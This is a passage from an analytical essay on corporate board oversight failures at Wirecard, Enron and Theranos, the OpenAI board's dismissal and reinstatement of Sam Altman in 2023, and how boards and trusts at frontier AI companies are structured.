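Braun owned only about 7 percent of Wirecard and could not remove its supervisors, so they had no such excuse. Tina Kleingarn learned in the spring of 2017 that EY might refuse to approve the accounts, and she resigned from the supervisory board at the end of that year.

She explained her reasons in a letter to the chairman, Wulf Matthias. According to press accounts after the insolvency, she criticised the company's governance and how the management board informed and treated its supervisors. She did not allege fraud and had no proof of any. Wirecard joined the DAX nine months after she left, and investors learned about the letter only after the company had collapsed.

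German law makes it risky for supervisory board members to resign and publicly say why. They must keep the company's secrets, and disclosing them without permission can be a crime, so Kleingarn could hardly have told a newspaper about EY's threat. But any member may require the management board to report to the full supervisory board on a particular subject, and may call a meeting if the chair refuses to. While still a member, Kleingarn could have used these powers to put EY's open questions to all her colleagues in writing. Even if they had ignored her, they could not have claimed later that they didn't know.

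By leaving, Kleingarn avoided blame for what followed, but the board lost the member who had insisted on talking to the auditors. When Tevanian left Theranos, its board had also lost a director who raised objections.

### Unanimous votes at Enron

Enron's directors described their relations as harmonious and could recall only two dissents in many years. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, all of those interviewed said they had greatly respected the senior executives and trusted their integrity.

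This evidence comes from the directors' own memories, and the same lawyers represented all 13. Unanimous votes can also hide disagreement if management withdraws proposals that would have failed. Yet the directors apparently stayed calm even when the figures were alarming. In April 2001 management told them that 64 percent of Enron's international investments were "troubled" or performing below expectations, and that Enron's books overvalued some foreign assets by $2.3 billion. Four months later Skilling resigned suddenly, and no director treated it as a reason to examine the company more closely.

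Boards rarely oppose management at healthy companies either. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), by Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, examined the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 percent of the issues they discussed. Management gave them only one option on 99 percent of the issues.

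But the boards were not entirely passive. They asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on about 8 percent. In 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes. So a lack of dissenting votes is weak evidence that a board is bad, and whether directors ask for information may be a better test. Enron's directors look worse on that test, because they did not ask for LJM's annual report or the deal approval forms. However, the minutes leave out private conversations, and directors of these partly state-owned companies may depend less on the chief executive than most directors do.

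### Why directors keep their doubts to themselves

James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies for *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005). Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately have the same doubt, but each thinks the others don't. When a company was performing poorly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. Directors who made this mistake were less likely to speak up, and the company was then more likely to stick with the failing strategy.

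Suppose six of a board's ten outside directors have doubts. Each would speak if he thought at least three others agreed, but each guesses that only one does. Nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm their guesses. If the chair asked all ten to write down their main worry before the meeting, the six would immediately learn that they shared doubts.

Enron's directors were unlikely to make such a discovery, because they did not regularly meet without management. But the study can't show that pluralistic ignorance was the problem there, because it concerned business strategy rather than fraud and relied on directors' own reports of their opinions. Enron's directors said they had felt few doubts. If that is true, they would have learned from a private meeting only that they all trusted the same people.

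Directors may also have a social reason to keep quiet. In *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), Westphal and Poonam Khanna studied directors who had helped to reduce a chief executive's power, for example by appointing a separate chair. Directors on other boards then invited them to fewer informal meetings and asked for their advice less often. Those who had been treated this way were less likely to support such changes again. This kind of punishment leaves no record, so it would not appear in any of the three companies' files.

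### Is charisma an explanation?

The common explanation that Theranos's board deferred to Holmes because of her charisma may reflect hindsight. Carreyrou writes that her finance chief, Henry Mosley, felt this charisma whenever he entered her office, and that she had the presence of someone much older. But Carreyrou wrote this after the fraud had come to light, and nobody measured her charisma while the directors were deciding whether to trust her. If she had failed to persuade the board in 2008, people might have seen the same manner as immature.

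Bradley Agle and colleagues tested the idea more carefully in *Does CEO Charisma Matter?* (2006). They asked senior managers to rate the charisma of 128 chief executives of large American companies, and compared the ratings with the companies' results before and after. Managers gave higher ratings to chief executives whose companies had done well, but the ratings did not predict later results. People seem to find a chief executive charismatic partly because the company is doing well.

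This makes charisma a poor explanation for trust in a company that fakes its results, since the faked results may be why its leader seems charismatic. Holmes may also have been unusually persuasive, as the two-hour meeting in 2008 suggests, but several investors with experience in medical technology turned her down. According to Carreyrou, when the venture capital firm MedVenture asked her in 2004 how her system differed from an existing product, she could not answer and left.

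### When directors are liable for failing to oversee

Most Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as the law allows, but they may not do so for disloyalty or bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's supreme court held that the *Caremark* duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, so directors who breach it can owe damages personally. But shareholders must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its reports, not just that they were too trusting.

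Courts have let more of these cases proceed since *Marchand* in 2019. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. A Delaware judge allowed the main claim to proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid in full.

Outside directors rarely pay anything themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases from 1980 to 2005 in which outside directors of listed American companies had paid out of their own pockets.

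Enron is one of the 13. In January 2005, 18 former directors agreed to settle a lawsuit by shareholders for $168 million. Insurance covered $155 million, and ten of the directors paid the other $13 million themselves. This came to 10 percent of their pre-tax profit from selling Enron shares, so they kept the remaining 90 percent:

**$13 million ÷ 0.10 = $130 million in profit**

The average payment was $1.3 million, less than four years of an Enron director's pay. In a similar settlement the same year, directors of WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed in 2002, paid a total of about $25 million of their own money because the pension fund leading the lawsuit insisted on it.

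A hypothetical example shows how weak this incentive is. Suppose a director thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his company is a fraud and he will have to pay $1.3 million. Silence then costs him $13,000 on average. If objecting gives him a 5 percent chance of losing a year's pay of $350,000, it costs him $17,500 on average. A director who cared only about money would say nothing. If he thought the chance was 10 percent, silence would cost him $130,000 and he would object. The threat of liability therefore mostly influences directors who already have strong suspicions, and it gives the others little reason to find out more.

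### Theranos and Wirecard

The SEC did not sue Theranos's outside directors, prosecutors did not charge them, and they do not appear to have paid investors anything. An oversight claim would have been awkward to bring, because any damages go to the company and not directly to its shareholders. Investors sued Theranos and its executives for fraud instead. The directors' main loss was their own investments, which included $85,000 from James Mattis, according to Dark Daily.

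In Germany, Wirecard's insolvency administrator sued executives and supervisors over unsecured loans to Ocap, the company that received €100 million a few months before the collapse. In September 2024 a Munich court ordered Braun and other former management board members to pay €140 million, but dismissed the claim against Stefan Klestil, the supervisory board's former deputy chair. The ruling could be appealed.

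On paper, German law is stricter than Delaware's. A supervisory board member is liable for ordinary negligence and has to prove that he took proper care. But the company must still show that his failure caused the loss. That is difficult when executives were deceiving the board, since they might have deceived a more careful one too.

### Directors' later careers

Directors are more likely to suffer damage to their careers than to pay money personally. Suraj Srinivasan (2005) studied 409 American companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. Where the correction reduced past profits, 48 percent of the outside directors left within three years, compared with 33 percent at companies that had performed similarly without a correction. Audit committee members were especially likely to leave after serious corrections. The directors also lost about a quarter of their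 seats on other boards.

Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani (2007) studied companies whose shareholders had sued for fraud. Outside directors did not leave these companies unusually often, but they lost seats on other boards, and they lost more when the fraud was severe. Both studies suggest that other companies take notice, but neither can show how many directors were pushed out and how many chose to do less board work after a bad experience.

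Directors with careers outside the boardroom had less to fear. James Mattis, a Theranos director, became US secretary of defence, and John Mendelsohn of Enron's audit committee ran his cancer centre until 2011. But Lord Wakeham, who also sat on Enron's audit committee, stepped down as chairman of Britain's Press Complaints Commission in 2002.

Some evidence suggests that opposing management can help a director's career. Jeffrey Coles and Chun-Keung Hoi (2003) studied Pennsylvania companies that could choose to reject a state law protecting them from takeovers. Directors whose boards rejected all of the law's protections were about three times as likely to gain seats at other companies as those whose boards kept them. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016) studied China, where listed companies have to disclose how independent directors vote. They found that independent directors who dissented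 later gained more board seats and were less likely to face sanctions from regulators.

These findings do not necessarily contradict the coldness that Westphal and Khanna observed, because a director can lose friends and still gain seats. They also concern objections that outsiders could see. Tevanian and Kleingarn objected in private, so shareholders looking for a sceptical director could not have known that either was a good candidate.

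## OpenAI's board in November 2023

Avie Tevanian at Theranos and Tina Kleingarn at Wirecard raised their doubts almost alone and then left. At OpenAI, four of the six directors agreed they could not trust the chief executive, Sam Altman, and dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four left the board.

OpenAI's directors did not accuse Altman of inventing revenue or faking a product, and the company did not collapse. Its later history therefore can't show whether they were right, whereas Enron's bankruptcy showed that its directors had been too trusting.

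### The six directors

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to attract investors. The non-profit's board controlled both. A non-profit has no shareholders to vote its directors out. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in any subject) benefits all of humanity.

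| Director | Main job | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Co-founder |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI; chaired the board | Co-founder, close to Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Co-founder; held a stake in the company |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Quora was a large customer of OpenAI |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; researcher at RAND, a policy institute | Advised the same AI policy centre as Toner |
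| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security | Once worked with Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to a competitor |

In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity. That majority existed only among the four directors who remained, since three of the six had been independent before the dismissal.

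The New York Stock Exchange's test of independence did not apply to OpenAI, which was not listed, but D'Angelo might have failed it, depending on how much Quora spent with OpenAI. The company had openly defended having a customer on the board, which it said it found helpful (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2024). Toner's tie was less direct. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic.

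Early in 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, an investor, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. Nobody replaced them, which left six directors. The four who dismissed Altman were just enough for a majority, though they would have been a minority of the original nine. They would have lost that majority if OpenAI had filled two of the vacancies with people loyal to Altman, which may be one reason they hurried.

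Altman became chief executive in 2019, and of the other directors only Toner joined after that. The board's co-option (the share of directors who joined under him) was therefore low:

**1 ÷ 6 = 0.17**

That is well below the average of 0.47 at large listed companies, and it fits Coles and colleagues' finding that less co-opted boards are more willing to dismiss a CEO. But the figure depends on the start date, as it did at Enron. If we count from 2015, when Altman began helping to lead OpenAI, it could be as high as 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

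### Evidence from the Musk lawsuit

Most of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and later started a competing AI company, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the non-profit mission. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, former directors and executives testified in person or in recorded depositions.

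On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court therefore did not rule on whether Altman had misled the board.

The witnesses were under oath, but few of them were neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, had since founded their own AI companies. Sutskever also had a reason to want OpenAI to do well, because he still held a stake he valued at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

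### How the directors built their case

Sutskever started the process. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his October 2025 deposition, published in part as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He testified that after several directors had left, he took his concerns to Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, who asked him for screenshots.

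Ilya Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. The independent directors had thus learned of one another's doubts, and those of a senior insider, without Altman present. Enron's outside directors did not routinely meet without their chief executive.

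The evidence came from very few people. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor where Altman previously worked, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo as witnesses, explaining that "it didn't occur to me", and did not discuss interviewing them with the other directors.

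One of the most serious claims concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared the model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever repeated her account in the memo without asking the lawyer concerned. Two years later he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

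This resembles the way the prestige of Theranos's board or EY's approvals at Wirecard passed from one person to the next, except that here people passed on an accusation rather than a reassurance. A 52-page document can look like the work of many witnesses when it rests mainly on one. But this one was better evidence than rumour, because much of it was copies of actual messages. Murati has also confirmed her part under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal department. The independent directors also had their own experience of Altman to go on.

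### What they said Altman had withheld

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company did. In a 2024 podcast, she had also alleged that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She further alleged that after her article appeared, he had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

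ChatGPT was a small release by OpenAI's standards at the time, built on an existing model, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Failing to announce it to the board would be a minor lapse if it happened once, but Toner presented it as typical. She testified that no single act had led to Altman's dismissal and described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

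McCauley similarly testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said that Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises and that other people at the company had copied his dishonesty. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's board should not accept unreliable information from its chief executive. But Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion was based on facts they had asked him to assume.

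A pattern of small deceptions is much harder to prove to outsiders than a forged bank statement. Wirecard's board could point to a missing €1.9 billion, but each item that OpenAI's directors could have published had a possible innocent explanation, and publishing some of them would have exposed the employees who had supplied them.

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The board announced on Friday 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. It appointed Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though it expected him to stay on as president.

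Altman later testified at trial that he was completely shocked. He said he told the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). Brockman resigned the same day. Three others followed within hours, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

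At a meeting with the directors that weekend, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because the directors' task was to see that AI benefits humanity, and closing the company might in some circumstances serve that better than keeping it open. Sutskever could also imagine such circumstances, but did not think they existed then. Toner's answer must have sounded to employees whose jobs were at stake as if the board did not care whether the company survived.

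The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive. Toner has publicly disputed this and denies arranging the call with Anthropic, according to Marketing AI Institute. She and Sutskever agree that there was a call. The talks ended very quickly.

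Murati was working to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. He did not trust the directors' reasons either. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit there, and the company prepared to take on much of OpenAI's workforce. On Monday employees published a letter saying they might resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless all the directors stepped down and reinstated the two men. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* gives a final count of over 750.

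Sutskever was one of them. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal either way.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. The departing directors got two things in return: Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and the new directors promised an independent review. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer.

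### What the employees' letter shows

The letter is evidence that Altman had support, since nine out of ten employees are unlikely to sign such a letter for a leader they despise. It is weaker evidence that he had been honest with the board, because most of the signatories had never seen him deal with the directors and had not read Sutskever's memo. They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and that sale might have fallen through if he had not returned.

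It is also unclear from the letter how many employees would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and refusing might have been awkward if Altman returned. Still, the directors could not safely treat the letter as a bluff. If even half the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have kept control of a badly weakened company while those employees continued their work outside its oversight. Microsoft had also negotiated access to the technology it was paying OpenAI to develop.

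Unlike Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos, Altman could not vote directors out, but his staff and main investor could make the board's decision ineffective. According to Field (2026), Zilis testified that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them" and that she found this terrifying.

### The replies from Altman and Microsoft

At the trial, Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer pressed him on the directors' accusations of lying, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

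Nadella criticized the directors' competence. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, suspected some "jealousies", and thought the whole affair was "amateur city". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted stability, so he was hardly impartial. But an investor in his position would normally want to know if a chief executive was unreliable, and the directors had failed to persuade him that Altman was.

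### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale began the promised review on 8 December 2023 and finished it three months later, after conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's published summary of the findings is more favorable to the old board than one might expect, given that the company had just replaced it.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that its statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. According to the review, the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. But the directors acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They did not expect to destabilise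 the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last finding is narrower than it sounds, because conduct that does not mandate removal can still justify it. The summary also confirms that the directors gave their real reasons, but readers cannot tell from it whether those reasons were correct or whether Altman deceived the board.

The finding about safety does not necessarily conflict with Murati's testimony about the safety board. Directors who thought the model was harmless could still have lost confidence in Altman if he lied to her about a review.

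OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). A company may have good reasons for this, such as protecting employees who spoke in confidence, but OpenAI could have released an edited version. KPMG had secured the right to publish its Wirecard findings whether or not the boards agreed. At OpenAI, Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, decided with their colleagues what to release. The two had joined the board as part of the agreement to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of nothing to suggest that they were not independent, but a finding against Altman would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end. Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that the public never learned what had really happened.

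### The board that replaced it

In March 2024 OpenAI added three more outside directors, and Altman regained his seat.

| | Outside directors in November 2023 | Outside directors in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | D'Angelo, Bret Taylor, Larry Summers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
| Had led a large organisation | None | Taylor (software company Salesforce), Summers (US Treasury, Harvard), Desmond-Hellmann (Gates Foundation), Seligman (Sony Entertainment), Simo (delivery company Instacart) |
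| Had worked on AI policy | McCauley, Toner | None |

The new directors were far more prominent than the old ones and had much more experience of large companies. Taylor had been through a corporate crisis before, as chair of Twitter's board when Musk bought the company. An analyst told CIO Dive that corporate customers could be assured "adults are now running the company". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new members lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

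Most members of OpenAI's board had run businesses or large institutions, and at least two came from technology companies. In that respect, the board was more like Enron's, which was also full of capable people, than Theranos's. Experience would probably have helped with the mistakes of November 2023, such as failing to prepare investors, but it does not make a director more likely to doubt what the chief executive says.

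The change also made the board more Altman's own. Counting from 2019, five of the seven directors had joined under him:

**5 ÷ 7 = 0.71**

Some of the increase is unavoidable because every new director counts as co-opted. Taylor and Summers also needed the consent of the directors they replaced. But every new member had seen what happened to the directors who voted against Altman. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees, which might help the board hear complaints without relying on two or three executives to pass them on.

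### Overpowered or mistaken?

On the more favourable reading, OpenAI's directors did what Enron's should have done. They noticed that they were not getting reliable information, listened to senior employees, met without the chief executive and acted before any disaster. They lost because they could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Two of them, Toner and McCauley, had no shares to protect and gave up their seats, so it is hard to argue that they acted out of self-interest.

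The less favourable reading is that the directors made a major decision on evidence they had not properly checked, with no plan for the next day. Sutskever, who had voted for the decision, said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft. When people asked them why they had acted, they had little to offer beyond one sentence about candour.

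The directors could have been right about Altman and still have handled his dismissal badly. The evidence that they handled it badly is stronger, because it comes from WilmerHale and one of the four directors as well as from the directors' opponents. The evidence that they had reason to distrust him is also substantial, but nobody has tested it in public and reached a verdict.

OpenAI's directors had a reason not to tell Altman they planned to dismiss him, since Holmes had kept her job in 2008 by persuading her directors to change their minds. But they could have put him on paid leave while a law firm examined the memo and interviewed its witnesses, as Enron's board put Andrew Fastow on leave. The staff might have rebelled at that too, but an investigation is easier to defend for a few weeks than a dismissal the board gave no examples to justify.

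Above all, the board needed Murati's support. She had supplied much of the evidence, she was popular with the staff, and the board had chosen her to run the company. But the board had not made sure that she would defend its decision in public. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. If Murati had told the staff in November 2023 what she told the court in 2026, they would at least have known what the board was accusing Altman of before signing the letter.

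## Who sits on the boards of frontier AI companies, and what the failures suggest

Of the six people on OpenAI's board in November 2023, only Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo are still there. The other current directors joined after Altman got his job back. Under a structure adopted in October 2025, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Each has its own board, but most directors sit on both.

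Four other companies are leading AI developers or own one: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Alphabet, which owns Google; Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own models; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns xAI. Alphabet and Meta elect directors every spring. The table lists those they elected in 2025, some of whom may have left since.

| Company | Directors | Knowledge of AI | Ties | Who controls the votes |
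|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group (September 2026) | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Several have run technology companies; two AI safety researchers attend without a vote | Taylor co-founded Sierra, an AI company; D'Angelo runs Quora, which was a large customer in 2023 | The OpenAI Foundation |
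| Anthropic (November 2026) | Daniela Amodei (chair), Dario Amodei, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, Yasmin Razavi; one seat vacant | Dario Amodei is an AI researcher; none of the outside directors is | The Amodeis are siblings; investors elected Razavi | A trust for four seats, the seven co-founders for three |
| SpaceX (June 2026) | Elon Musk (chair), Roelof Botha, Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Antonio Gracias and others | Mostly technology investors | Many have done business with Musk for years | Musk, with about 82 percent |
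| Alphabet (spring 2025) | John Hennessy (chair), Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Sundar Pichai, Frances Arnold, Marty Chávez, John Doerr, Roger Ferguson, Ram Shriram, Robin Washington | Hennessy, Page and Brin are computer scientists | Doerr and Shriram were early investors in Google | Page and Brin together, with just over half |
| Meta (spring 2025) | Mark Zuckerberg (chair) and 14 others, including Marc Andreessen, Patrick Collison and Hock Tan | Several founded software companies | Tan ran Broadcom, which designs chips for Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent |

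None of the voting outside directors named here made a career in AI safety. Similarly, none of Theranos's ten outside directors had worked in laboratory testing. The AI boards are better placed in some respects. Hennessy is an eminent computer scientist, and Nakasone ran the National Security Agency, so he knows a great deal about cyberattacks, one of the main dangers AI companies worry about.

### Who could dismiss the chief executive

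Musk controls SpaceX at least as firmly as Elizabeth Holmes controlled Theranos. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of those shares. SpaceX's directors therefore do not seem able to dismiss him, whereas the Theranos board could have voted to dismiss Holmes before she replaced its members.

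CII (2026), an association of large investors, objected to another clause, which lets the Class B holders elect 51 percent of the board as long as one Class B share exists. Musk could therefore sell most of his stock and still choose most of the directors.

The three directors have long histories with Musk, though SpaceX counts them all as independent. Ehrenpreis also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and SpaceX expected him to chair the committee for pay and nominations, according to Business Reporter. Glein attended SpaceX board meetings as an observer for more than 16 years before he became a director and the expected head of the audit committee. Botha was finance chief at PayPal when Musk ran it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). These ties need not make anyone dishonest, but the directors who check SpaceX's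 accounts and set Musk's pay have mostly benefited from their relationships with him.

Founders who keep control argue that it lets them ignore investors who want quick profits. This argument is stronger at an AI company than at most others, because a founder with enough votes can delay a dangerous product and accept the loss. But he can also release it over everyone's objections, and the directors cannot stop him.

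Anthropic divides control among more people. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot outvote the other six. In the filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The special share does not determine who fills the other four board seats.

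### The directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust

Those four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people who own no Anthropic stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust itself cannot dismiss Amodei. But the Trust elects and removes directors who could.

Four of seven is a majority, but the Trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of the four, and the founders will probably control that committee, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026). If the company and the Trust cannot agree, employees may get a vote.

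| Seats | Who chooses |
|---|---|
| 3 | The co-founders |
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 1 | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |

If the founders' three directors backed Amodei, the board could dismiss him only if all four other directors voted to do so. The director in the seventh seat would have the deciding vote, and the founders would have had a say in choosing that director.

In the autumn of 2026 the Trust had no majority because one of its seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong, counts three directors on each side and adds that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* still listed only six directors in November. A vacancy matters more on a board this evenly divided, as OpenAI's directors had learned in 2023, when departures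 gave Altman's critics four votes out of six.

The Trust's three directors are Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has often had to decide whether test results were good enough to release a product that might harm people. But drug companies test against standards that regulators have refined for decades, and AI companies have no equivalent.

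The trustees come from similarly varied fields. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, works in global health. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

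That criticism seems fair, although the trustees' main task is to choose directors, which depends more on judging people well than on knowing machine learning. Bernanke has handled a crisis in which experts disagreed and delay was harmful. Still, if no trustee can judge safety research, the trustees will struggle to tell whether a director can judge it or only sounds confident. George Shultz was by most accounts an excellent judge of people, but he filled the Theranos board with people who could not check the product.

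The trustees own no stock in the company, but other interests could still influence them. Tino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to take a job at Anthropic. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, much as Enron's consultants did. Existing trustees also choose new ones "in consultation with the company", according to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment.

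The directors, unlike the trustees, will own stock. From 2027, each outside director will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, according to Financial Express:

**$325,000 ÷ $425,000 = 76 percent in stock**

A delay to a new model could lower the value of those shares. The money means little to Hastings, a billionaire, but the board might one day want to appoint a university researcher to whom it would mean a lot.

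Shareholders and founders can also dissolve the Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that this requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the Trust in a dispute over whether a model was safe enough to release. The need for unanimity among the founders is a safeguard as long as at least one of them sides with the Trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold the company to account only up to a point, because all it can do is replace directors.

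### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI put its AI safety experts on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust. Nakasone is also a member, according to Inside Philanthropy.

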